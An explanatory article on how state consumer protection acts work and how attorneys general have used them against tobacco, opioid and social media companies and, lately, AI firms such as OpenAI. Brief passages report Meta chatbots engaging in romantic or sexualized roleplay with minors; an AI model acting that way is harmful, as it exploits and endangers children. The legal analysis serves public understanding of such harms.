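# State consumer protection law as a tool for regulating AI chatbots: the eight-state suits against OpenAI

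## What a state consumer protection act forbids and what an attorney general can do with it

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, in their own state courts. They accuse the company of endangering children and misleading the public about the product's safety (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The suits rest mainly on state consumer protection laws, most of which date from the 1960s and 1970s (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026).

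An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue companies in the name of the state. A consumer protection act is a state statute that bans deceptive business practices and often unfair ones. Lawyers call it a UDAP statute, for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Every state has one, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Unfair, Deceptive and Abusive Practices (UDAP)*. Once a practice has begun, or looks about to begin, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something), restitution (money back for consumers) and, usually, civil penalties paid to the state. These acts set up no general licensing system, and a company does not have to show its product to the attorney general before selling it.

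### From Washington to the states

State consumer protection acts take most of their vocabulary from federal law. In 1914 Congress passed the Federal Trade Commission Act, which created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and outlawed "unfair methods of competition". Congress deliberately left the phrase undefined. According to the conference report on the bill, there was "no limit to human inventiveness in this field", so a list of bad practices would never be complete.

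The 1914 wording of the FTC Act mainly protected honest competitors, and protected consumers only as a side effect. In *FTC v. Raladam* (1931), the Supreme Court rejected an FTC order against the seller of an obesity "cure" because the commission had not shown that the advertising hurt rival businesses. Congress responded in 1938 with the Wheeler-Lea Act, which also banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and so let the FTC act on harm to consumers without showing harm to competitors.

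But neither a state nor a cheated customer could sue under the federal act, and the FTC was a single agency covering the whole country. Many states passed their own acts during and after what *Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws* describes as a wave of consumerism that began in the mid-1960s. They borrowed from several models. Iowa's act dates from 1965, according to *Iowa*, a chapter in a lawyers' survey of state law, and Arizona's from 1967, according to The SLIHCQ Database's *Ariz. Rev. Stat. §§ 44-1521 through 44-1534*. Both list old fraud terms such as false pretense and false promise. Nebraska in 1969 and Idaho in 1971 drew on the Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a model list of forbidden sales tricks. Montana copied the federal phrase in 1973, and its ban, in the Montana Legislature's *Unlawful practices* (2023), is still one sentence long. West Virginia copied the same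 phrase in 1974, as did Nebraska in a second act. Arkansas in 1971 and Kansas in 1973 instead built their acts on "deceptive" and "unconscionable" practices.

Because state acts copied the federal ban, a state lawyer who faces a new kind of product starts with decades of federal rulings about older ones. The Idaho Legislature's *Consumer Protection Act* requires courts to give "great weight" to how the FTC and the federal courts interpret the federal ban. The Arizona Legislature's *Unlawful practices; intended interpretation of provisions* allows Arizona's courts to use those interpretations as a guide.

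### Deceptive practices and puffery

The FTC set out the usual test in its 1983 policy statement on deception. A statement, omission or other practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. Some states have looser wording. Iowa's *Consumer frauds*, section 714.16 of the state code, defines deception as an act with the "tendency or capacity to mislead a substantial number of consumers" about a material fact. An Arizona appeals court, in *Madsen v. Western American Mortgage* (1985), asked what the least sophisticated reader would take from the words.

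Suppose a company sells magnetic building tiles for small children in a box labeled "safe for ages three and up". The plastic cracks in ordinary play and releases magnets small enough to swallow, which can injure a child's bowel. The label is deceptive because parents would take it to rule out such a hazard, and most would not buy the tiles if they knew. It would be deceptive even if no child had yet swallowed a magnet. If the box made no safety claim but the company had many injury reports on file, the state could base its case on the company's failure to disclose the hazard.

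Some states also require sellers to produce evidence for their claims. In Iowa it is deceptive to advertise that a product has certain uses, benefits or performance characteristics without a reasonable basis for the claim at the time, and the seller must show that it had one. The Kansas list of deceptive practices, in Justia's *Deceptive acts and practices* (2012), has a similar item. The toy company would have to bring its crack tests to court. If it never ran any, it would probably lose on that point without any argument about how dangerous the tiles are.

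The law does not treat puffery, which is praise too vague to prove true or false, as deception. "The most fun in any toy box" is puffery, but "safe for ages three and up" is probably not, since a laboratory can test it. Claims that a product is "safe" or "responsible" are harder to classify when the company offers no measure of either.

*Unconscionable acts and practices*, published by the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, includes a 1973 official comment on the Kansas act that gives the example of a paint job that will last two years. A seller who tells a customer that, in his opinion, it will last five has misstated a fact, even though he called it an opinion. A seller who gives the opinion that the paint will "wear like iron" has said something that can't be tested. But under the act, a misleading opinion still weighs towards a finding of unconscionability if a consumer is likely to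 rely on it to their detriment. A company that defends its slogans in Kansas as mere opinion may therefore avoid liability under one section of the act and still face a claim under the next.

### Unfair and unconscionable practices

A practice can be unfair, and therefore illegal, even if it misled nobody. Courts use two tests for unfairness. The older one comes from a 1964 FTC statement on cigarette advertising, which the Supreme Court quoted in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972). Under it, courts consider whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers. Critics objected that almost anything could fail such a test, and in 1980 the FTC made consumer injury the main consideration. Congress wrote this narrower test into the federal act in 1994. The injury must be substantial, consumers must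 have no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or to competition must not outweigh it.

Iowa's definition of an unfair practice closely follows the narrower test. According to the survey chapter *Montana*, that state's Supreme Court adopted the older test, which lawyers call the S&H standard. In *Rohrer v. Knudson* (2009), the court described an unfair practice as one that offends established public policy and either substantially injures consumers or is unethical, oppressive or the like. Conduct that is not unfair in Iowa because its benefits outweigh its harms could therefore still be unfair in Montana.

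If the box of magnetic tiles had no words on it, it would make no false claim. Selling the tiles would still be an unfair practice under the Iowa test if a stronger seam would cost a few cents per tile, because the injury is severe and parents cannot see a hairline crack inside the plastic. A company can often fix a deception by changing the box, but to fix the unfairness it would probably have to change the toy, unless a warning was enough to let parents avoid the danger.

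An unconscionable practice takes gross advantage of a consumer's weakness. Idaho's courts must consider whether the seller exploited someone who could not reasonably protect their own interests because of infirmity, ignorance, illiteracy "or similar factor", whether the deal was excessively one-sided, and whether the sales conduct would outrage the public conscience. The Kansas comment describes unconscionability as over-reaching, "not necessarily deception". Its examples are selling an English-language encyclopedia to a buyer who does not read English, and selling two expensive vacuum cleaners to two poor families who share one apartment and one rug. Neither state lists youth, though a lawyer could argue that it is a similar factor.

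Courts have set limits on what counts as unconscionable. The case notes under the Kansas section include *State ex rel. Stovall v. Confimed.com* (2002), in which a buyer in a sting operation obtained Viagra from an out-of-state doctor through a website. The court found no unconscionable act. When a Kansas case raises both unconscionability and deception, the judge decides the first and the jury decides the second.

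### What the state does not have to prove

In an ordinary fraud suit, a customer must show that the seller made a false statement and knew it was false, and that the customer relied on it and lost something as a result. Consumer protection acts relax only some of these requirements for private plaintiffs. An Idaho buyer must show an "ascertainable loss of money or property". Iowa's separate act for private suits requires a similar loss and a seller who knew or should have known that the practice was unlawful, according to Whitfield Law's *Iowa Supreme Court Reverses Consumer-Fraud Verdict Against Residential Home Builder*. Arkansas narrowed private suits in 2017 (American Bar Association, 2019), and a claimant there must now prove an actual financial loss that came from relying on the unlawful practice.

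An attorney general can skip most of that. In Iowa, the state can seek an injunction or money back for consumers without proving reliance, damages, intent to deceive or that the company knew a claim was false. Arizona and Kansas law cover deceptive practices whether or not they have misled anyone. A parent who spots the cracked tile in time has lost at most the price of a toy and is unlikely to hire a lawyer, but the state's case is as strong as if the parent had missed it.

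States differ most in what they must prove about the company's knowledge or intent. Idaho's ban applies where a seller knows, or with due care should know, that it is engaging in the practice, so the state must show at least carelessness. Kansas requires knowledge or reason to know for most false claims, but a wilful act for omissions. Iowa's generous rule also has an exception for omissions, where the state must show that the company concealed a material fact intending others to rely on the concealment. A violation based on silence about a known danger is therefore harder to prove than one based on a false statement about it, and the evidence is usually in the company's own files.

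### The eight statutes compared

The table compares the main bans in the code sections. The Arkansas wording is from FindLaw (2024). Nebraska has two acts. The first, on the Nebraska Legislature's site, repeats the federal phrase. The second, in Justia's *Deceptive trade practices; enumerated* (2023), lists 22 practices. Another section of the second act bans unconscionable acts by suppliers, according to the survey chapter *Nebraska*.

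| State | Code text | Deception | Unfairness | Unconscionability | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Arizona Legislature, 44-1522 | Deceptive acts, fraud, false promises, omission of material facts | General ban, no definition in the section | No separate ban | For omissions, intent that others rely on them |
| Arkansas | FindLaw, 4-88-107 | A list, plus any other false or deceptive act | No general ban | General ban, plus a specific one on exploiting consumers who cannot protect themselves | "Knowingly" for false product claims and for exploitation, nothing in the general clause |
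| Idaho | Idaho Legislature, 48-603 | A list, plus any other misleading, false or deceptive act | The word appears in the opening line, but the list has no general item for it | General ban, with factors in 48-603C | Knew or should have known |
| Iowa | Iowa Legislature, 714.16 | General ban with a definition | General ban with a definition | No separate ban | None, except for omissions |
| Kansas | Justia, 50-626, and Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, 50-627 | General ban with an open list | No general ban | General ban with an open list of factors | Knowledge or reason to know for most false claims, wilfulness for omissions and exaggeration |
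| Montana | Montana Legislature, 30-14-103 | General ban, no definition in the section | General ban, no definition in the section | No separate ban | None in the section |
| Nebraska | Nebraska Legislature, 59-1602, and Justia, 87-302 | General ban, plus the list of 22 | General ban, no definition in the section | In the second act, outside 87-302 | None in the general ban, "knowingly" for a few listed items |
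| West Virginia | West Virginia Code, 46A-6-104 | General ban, no definition in the section | General ban, no definition in the section | No separate ban in the section | None in the section |

Arkansas, Idaho and Kansas are exceptions because their acts have no general unfairness clause. A lawyer there who objects to how a product works, rather than to what its maker said about it, must argue that the design is unconscionable or misleading. Arizona was once in a similar position. Justia's *Unlawful practices; intended interpretation of provisions* (2005) does not contain the word "unfair", which the legislature added later.

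The acts also differ in which transactions they cover. Iowa's ban covers the sale or advertisement of merchandise, which includes services, but it defines a sale as one for cash or on credit. For a free product, the state would have to rely on the word "advertisement". Nebraska's act covers any commerce that directly or indirectly affects the people of the state. Nebraska's courts also require the practice to have an impact on the public, according to Justia's *Unfair competition; practices; unlawful* (2009). That requirement excludes private disputes, but a product on sale across the state should meet it easily.

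Business groups dislike how broad this wording is. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2023) accepted that consumers benefit from strong legal protection but warned of a "burgeoning and alarming trend" in suits under these acts. The worry has some merit, because a company in Montana has only one sentence of statute to guide it and may not learn that a practice was unfair until a court rules years later. But Congress chose broad wording deliberately in 1914, since sellers would always find a way around a list of banned practices, and the states that copied the phrase adopted that choice too.

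### Investigative demands

Much of an attorney general's advantage over a private plaintiff comes before any lawsuit. An attorney general who is still deciding whether to sue can send an investigative demand, which is a formal order to hand over documents or answer questions. A private plaintiff usually sees a company's internal documents only after filing a complaint, and often only after a judge has refused to dismiss it.

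Idaho's version requires "reason to believe" that someone has broken the act or is about to. The demand can go to anyone who seems to have relevant information, including the company, its suppliers and former employees. The recipient gets at least 20 days to respond and can ask a district court to narrow the demand or set it aside. Iowa's threshold is lower, because its attorney general may investigate on the belief that an investigation is in the public interest. The attorney general can then require sworn written reports, question people under oath, and examine records and samples of the merchandise. If a company refuses, a court can stop it from selling or advertising in the state and suspend its authority to do business there. Arizona's attorney general can issue subpoenas on reason to believe that a violation has happened or is coming, according to *In General*, a section of an Arizona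 legal treatise. The Montana Legislature's *Consumer Protection Act* (2023) also contains an investigative demand section.

For the magnetic tiles, the state would ask for the injury reports, the crack tests and any e-mail in which an engineer proposed a stronger seam. The reports would help show whether the company wilfully kept quiet, the tests whether it had a reasonable basis for calling the tiles "safe", and the e-mail what it would have cost to prevent the harm. The state may have these documents before it sues, so its complaint may quote the company's own staff.

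Many investigations end without a contested lawsuit. Idaho's attorney general must normally warn a company in writing before suing and give it a chance to settle, either through a consent judgment or by signing an "assurance of voluntary compliance". A company that signs an assurance admits no wrongdoing. But once a district court approves the assurance, it has the force of a court order, and a judge can punish a breach as contempt.

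## Lawsuits that changed products, from tobacco to Meta (1998 to August 2026)

A court order under a consumer protection act binds only the company that lost or settled. But in the 1990s, state attorneys general began suing in such numbers that one settlement could cover most of an industry. They sued first over cigarettes, then opioids, then social media.

### Tobacco and opioids

Smokers who sued cigarette makers almost always lost, because juries accepted that the smokers had known the risk. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the companies to recover what the state had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The companies' best defense did not work against the state, which had not chosen to take that risk. Other states filed similar suits, and many added claims under their consumer protection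 and antitrust acts. Minnesota relied heavily on those acts and took its case to trial in 1998.

The tobacco companies had agreed in June 1997 to a $368.5 billion national deal, but it needed an act of Congress, and the bill failed in the Senate a year later. In November 1998 the attorneys general of 46 states signed a smaller deal with the four largest manufacturers, the Master Settlement Agreement, which did not need Congress's approval. The companies promised about $206 billion over the first 25 years. They also gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, agreed not to aim advertising at young people, and opened internal documents to the public. To keep smaller manufacturers from undercutting the signatories, the settling states passed laws that made companies outside the deal pay into escrow accounts, which brought the agreement close to being a rule for the whole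 industry.

Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack the day they signed the settlement. The share of high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 21.9% in 2003, according to the federal Youth Risk Behavior Survey. States also raised cigarette taxes in those years, so the settlement explains only part of the fall. Its advertising limits probably reduced smoking less than the price increases did. A 2001 study by King and Siegel in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that the agreement had little effect on young people's exposure to cigarette advertising in magazines. The industry's spending on advertising and promotion more than doubled between 1998 and 2003, to about $15 billion, most of it on price discounts, according to the FTC.

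In an early opioid case, 26 states and the District of Columbia settled consumer protection claims against Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, in 2007 for $19.5 million and limits on its marketing. As overdose deaths kept rising, nearly every state and thousands of local governments sued manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies. Many added a claim of public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably harms the public. In 2022 three distributors and Johnson & Johnson completed settlements worth up to $26 billion. The distributors agreed to pool their shipment data in an independent clearinghouse to detect suspicious pharmacy orders, and Johnson & Johnson agreed to stop selling opioids in the United States for ten years.

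These terms are hard to credit with a measurable change, because opioid prescribing had been falling since 2012 and by 2022 most overdose deaths involved illegally made fentanyl. The nuisance claim also failed in Oklahoma, where the state's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

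### State suits against TikTok and Meta

Several of the states that later sued OpenAI were early to sue social media companies. Arkansas sued TikTok and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in March 2023. Iowa sued TikTok in January 2024 over the age rating it had claimed in Apple's app store, and Nebraska sued TikTok in May 2024. According to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Files Landmark Lawsuit Against TikTok in Nebraska State Court*, TikTok designed an addictive platform while presenting it as "family-friendly" and "safe" for young users.

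Nebraska alleges that TikTok misled parents through its advertising, its app store ratings and its dealings with parent-teacher associations. According to the state, internal documents show that TikTok knew compulsive use was rampant and that its age checks and parental controls did little. To prove deception, Nebraska does not have to show that TikTok made any particular child depressed.

In October 2024 another 14 attorneys general sued TikTok on the same day, each in their own jurisdiction, as the eight states would do against OpenAI two years later. Faulty redactions in Kentucky's complaint let reporters at NPR and Kentucky Public Radio read the hidden passages. In TikTok's tests, its 60-minute time-limit tool had cut teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

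TikTok argued in Indiana that a law about consumer transactions could not apply to it because nobody buys a free app. A trial judge agreed in 2023, but the state's Court of Appeals reversed him or her in 2024, reasoning that users give their personal data in exchange for the app. The ruling does not bind courts in other states, including Iowa, where the definition of a sale raises the same problem.

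The largest group of attorneys general formed against Meta, which 42 of them sued in October 2023, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Most filed jointly in a federal court in California, and the others filed in their own state courts. They accused Meta of encouraging excessive use among children and teenagers and of misleading the public about the risks. They also alleged that Meta had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, in breach of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 federal law. The joint case took almost three years to reach trial, and New Mexico, which had sued alone, went to trial first.

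### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta on 5 December 2023, mainly under the state's Unfair Practices Act of 1967. Federal law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the New Mexico Department of Justice said in a briefing on the case that it had targeted Meta's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products. Meta moved the case to federal court within two weeks, but it returned to state court, which refused to dismiss it in June 2024.

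The trial had two phases, one before a jury and one before Judge Bryan Biedscheid alone. The jury sat from 2 February to 24 March 2026 and considered two counts under New Mexico's act. It found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience, as Fortune (2026) reported. The second finding matters for states such as Idaho and Kansas, which also ban unconscionable practices. New Mexico's act is easier to apply to children, though, because it refers to a person's lack of experience or capacity.

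Much of the evidence came from Meta's own files. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes a June 2019 internal document about inappropriate contact with children on Instagram. The document reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In an October 2020 internal chat, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the adult–minor connections that broke the rules. Meta pointed to its published reports on how often users break its rules, but Biedscheid found them insufficient to correct what Meta had told the public. The reports were hard to find, and an expert testified that they measured only the problems Meta could detect.

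The act sets a maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, which leaves open how to count violations when a company makes the same statement to everyone in a state. Biedscheid told the jurors to count one violation for each New Mexican under 18 who had used the platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. The jury found 37,500 violations on the first count and, according to MLex, reached a similar finding on the second, for a total of 75,000. At the maximum penalty for each violation, the fine came to $375 million.

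The state had asked for about $2 billion. According to Quartz, it based its request on 208,000 monthly teenage users, a figure it attributed to Meta. At $5,000 each, that comes to $1.04 billion per count. A juror told the *Santa Fe New Mexican* that the lower number, 18% of the state's figure, was the panel's estimate of how many teenagers may have been affected. A state can usually prove deception without showing that anyone relied on it, but this instruction made jurors consider something close to reliance when they set the penalty. If the judge had told them to count every user who saw a false statement, the same facts would have produced a much larger sum.

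The second phase, in May, dealt with public nuisance. On 6 August Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram had substantially contributed to a youth mental health crisis that burdened schools, hospitals and police across the state. He treated the jury's 75,000 violations as evidence that Meta's conduct was unreasonable, so the consumer protection verdict helped prove the nuisance claim. He also drew on a California case that made paint companies pay to clean up lead paint. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan called the theory of liability the first of its kind.

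The evidence on causation is easier to dispute than the evidence on disclosure. An expert witness, Zachary Ward, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico students to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Ward adjusted for other factors in the survey, but a single survey cannot easily show whether heavy use causes depression or depressed teenagers spend more time online. Biedscheid also heard testimony about long-term and experimental studies, and he wrote that Meta's design choices made harm highly probable even without Ward's percentages. He accepted that many other things affect teenagers' mental health and that Meta's rivals share the blame. A 2024 survey in evidence found that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 50% used Instagram daily.

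Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year program, but Biedscheid cut it to five years, excluded money for new clinics or hospitals, and reduced the total to reflect Meta's share of the market. No New Mexico court had set up such a fund before, so he relied on rulings from elsewhere. In one of them, a 2025 opioid decision, a federal appeals court concluded that the law of West Virginia, one of the eight states now suing OpenAI, allows the same remedy.

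The judge also ordered changes to the products. Meta must limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours, and hide "like" counts unless a parent agrees to show them. It may not recommend a minor's account to adults who have no connection with the minor. Teenagers must see a banner with links to safety information at least once a week, and the state can review and approve the banner. Meta's AI chatbots must not engage in romantic or sexualized interactions with minors. Meta had expressed surprise that people did not use the chatbots as intended. Biedscheid answered that a company should expect users to misuse them in harmful ways.

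But he refused much of what the state wanted. He left infinite scroll, autoplay and the recommendation algorithms alone, partly because of free speech law and the federal law that shields platforms from liability, and partly because Meta was the only company in court. Limits on Meta alone could damage its business unreasonably, and strict age checks would probably send teenagers to other platforms. He considered these features a matter for legislatures and regulators. He mostly adopted Meta's own proposals on age checks, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient". He also rejected an outside safety monitor because the state had not defined what it would measure.

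Together the two phases cost Meta $942 million, subject to appeal. The new safeguards apply only to children in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing them, according to PBS. KANW (2026) reported that Torrez called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limited his office's ability to protect children online.

### The multistate settlement

The joint federal trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, testified. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not have to testify because the parties settled on 26 August. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, bringing the total to about $18 billion. Florida and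 New Mexico stayed out, TechSpot reported, so the main settlement included all eight states that sued OpenAI seven weeks later.

The main payments run over ten years. California expects at least $1.5 billion, New Jersey at least $525 million and Virginia $353 million. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called Meta's payment the highest of its kind and "way higher than opioids" (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*). No single opioid company agreed to pay as much, but the three distributors together agreed to pay more, and the four cigarette makers promised more than ten times as much. Meta had revenue of $201 billion in 2025 (Newsday, 2026), so $18 billion spread evenly over ten years would take less than 1% of that revenue each year. Meta's shares rose about 1% on the day.

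The product changes may matter more than the money. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the settlement as a consent judgment on the day it was announced, according to PPC Land (2026), so Meta cannot drop the changes as it could a voluntary policy. The table compares the settlement's main terms with New Mexico's order, using settlement details from JURIST, Smalley, PPC Land, and Jones and Stempel.

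| | New Mexico order, 6 August 2026 | Multistate settlement, 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | New Mexico | 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories |
| Duration | Five years, paused during appeals if Meta posts a bond | Ten years for the time limits |
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day without parental consent |
| Night access | No block | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. without parental consent |
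| Notifications | Off at night and in school hours, with exceptions | Off by default at night and during the school day |
| "Like" counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
| Recommendation algorithm | No order | Teenagers can choose a feed that is not personalized |
| Money | $567 million fund, plus $375 million in penalties | Up to $17.1 billion |

Meta also agreed to block image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and to improve its age checks. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said the terms went "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order". Weiser helped lead the case and had an interest in praising the result, but the comparison with New Mexico supports him. The settlement's limit of two hours a day is about 60 hours a month, a third less than Biedscheid allowed. The settlement also gives teenagers an alternative to the algorithm, which Biedscheid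 refused to alter. A settlement can include such terms because a company can agree to things that a judge might have no power to impose.

Meta urged YouTube and TikTok to adopt similar limits. It had a commercial reason to do so, since a teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok. The settlement accounts for this by allowing the time limits to become tighter if other social media companies accept similar terms. The states that settled with Meta must rely on persuasion or further suits to bring those companies in, because they have no laws like the ones the tobacco states used to bind companies outside their deal.

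Some critics thought the new rules did not go far enough, according to PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, wanted action on how platforms collect and use data. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) noted that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts would continue.

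### The dispute over regulation by litigation

Scholars have argued about this use of the courts since the tobacco deal. The political scientist Martha Derthick, in *Up in Smoke* (2002), objected that attorneys general and private lawyers had made national tobacco policy that belonged to legislatures. Some on the left shared this objection, including Robert Reich, President Clinton's former labor secretary, who wrote in 2000 that such lawsuits were end runs around the democratic process. Congress had considered the national tobacco deal but did not enact it. A settlement is also harder to undo than a law, because voters cannot repeal it.

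Defenders reply that the suits fill gaps left by Congress. Federal regulators had no power over cigarettes in 1998, and Congress did not grant it until 2009, when it also restricted brand sponsorship and merchandise. On social media, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House let it lapse. The charge of bypassing the legislature is weaker against a consumer protection suit than against a novel nuisance claim, because a legislature passed the consumer protection act and told the attorney general to enforce it. The charge is stronger when the remedy is a two-hour daily limit, which no legislature voted for and which has little to do with correcting a false statement.

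A more practical problem is that a lawsuit sets rules for only one company. Critics can cite Biedscheid, who found for the state but left the most important features alone for this reason. OpenAI made the same complaint when the eight states sued it. Its spokesperson called for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An attorney general could also sue the competitors, but that takes years and may produce different terms for each company.

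Many states hire outside lawyers for these cases and pay them a contingency fee, a share of the winnings. In December 1998 arbitrators awarded about $8.2 billion to the private lawyers who represented Florida, Mississippi and Texas against the tobacco companies. Critics fear that lawyers paid this way will prefer cash to changes in the defendant's conduct, and that attorneys general will give the work to political donors. The law professor Margaret Lemos argued in *Aggregate Litigation Goes Public* (2012) that citizens have less protection in an attorney general's suit than in a private class action, where a judge must check that the lawyers represent the class adequately.

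Courts have mostly allowed governments to hire private lawyers on contingency fees if government lawyers keep control of the case, as California's Supreme Court did in 2010 in litigation over lead paint. Arizona and Iowa, among other states, have capped these fees by law. The private firm Motley Rice appeared for New Mexico alongside the state's own lawyers. Under New Mexico's nuisance statute, a losing defendant pays the other side's reasonable attorney fee unless the attorney general or a district attorney handled the case alone. The fee therefore doesn't come out of the state's winnings, though the private lawyers still have a stake in the result.

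The best argument for the suits may be that they uncover internal documents. Wendy Wagner argued in *When All Else Fails* (2007) that litigation can extract information about risky products that companies have strong incentives to keep from regulators. The tobacco cases put millions of internal documents in public archives, where researchers still use them. Without New Mexico's suit, the public might never have seen the estimate of how many teenagers Instagram recommended to groomers. However, an early settlement can leave the files sealed.

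Research on attorneys general has described their work more than it has measured the results. Paul Nolette's *Federalism on Trial* (2015) traced the growth of multistate suits since the 1980s and showed how settlements with drug companies set national rules for pricing and marketing. *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement* (2018), by Cox, Widman and Totten, examined the consumer protection cases that state and federal enforcers resolved in 2014 and found wide differences between states. Neither study measured whether consumers ended up safer. The tobacco figures come closest to measuring that, and they suggest that the higher price did more than the conduct terms. The Meta settlement does not raise any price that teenagers pay, so it can work only through its conduct terms. Meta has six months from August 2026 to make the product changes, and the eight states sued OpenAI before anyone could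 know whether those changes helped.

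## First uses against AI companies (2024 to September 2026)

While the Meta cases moved slowly towards trial, state attorneys general were applying consumer protection acts to AI companies. They began with advertising claims that an auditor could check, and later objected to how chatbots behave with children.

### Guidance and a first settlement

On 16 April 2024 Andrea Campbell, the attorney general of Massachusetts, told businesses that existing state laws on consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security already covered AI (Massachusetts Attorney General, 2024). No state attorney general had issued such guidance before, according to Orrick's *Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2024). Oregon followed in December 2024 and California in January 2025.

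An advisory is only the office's reading of a statute, and a judge can disagree with it, but companies can learn from it which arguments to expect. Troutman Pepper's *Massachusetts issues advisory opinion* explained that false claims about an AI system's quality, value or usability could be unfair or deceptive in Massachusetts. Developers should take particular care that a system works as advertised if they do not know or control how it produces its results, as is the case with most chatbots. On this reading, a company that can't predict what its product will do should promise less, and can't use the unpredictability as an excuse afterwards.

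Texas reached the first settlement in September 2024, with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes and summaries for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software. Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A hallucination is false or misleading output from an AI system. Pieces also advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which is the same rate. Neither figure means much unless the company defines "critical" and "severe" and explains what it counted.

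A rate this low is also hard to prove. If Pieces counted errors per summary, a reviewer would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident of the claim. The company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a check, but someone with medical training would have had to read the sample.

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have violated the state's consumer protection act. Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, which Idaho's act also provides for. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, Pieces must define any metric it uses in its advertising. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reported that it can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the numbers. The terms last five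 years, but Pieces told HIPAA Journal that Texas could end them after one year on request.

Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and said the settlement was not financial. No court decided whether the figures were false. The settlement shows that a state can use an old statute to make an AI company explain a statistic, but it did not require the company to make its software more accurate. A state worried about what a chatbot tells a teenager would need a remedy that goes beyond advertising.

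### Two letters to the industry

By August 2025 the attorneys general had turned their attention to children's safety. On 18 August Paxton opened investigations of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to customizable characters. The investigations concerned possible privacy violations and AI-generated mental health services that might mislead children, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*. The same month, Reuters reported on internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children".

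A week after Paxton's announcement, 44 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, in a letter sent by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025). They said that because the companies profit from children's use of their products, the companies have legal obligations to those children as consumers. They argued that conduct that would be unlawful for a person is still inexcusable when a machine does it. They also admitted that social media had harmed children partly because government watchdogs acted too slowly.

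The August letter told companies to "err on the side of child safety" and warned that they would answer for knowingly harming children, but set no deadline and listed no features to change. In its press release, the National Association of Attorneys General acknowledged that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, was more specific about the conduct she objected to. In her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), she said it was as wrong for AI companies "to generate virtual conversations of that nature" as for an adult to have sexually inappropriate conversations with children.

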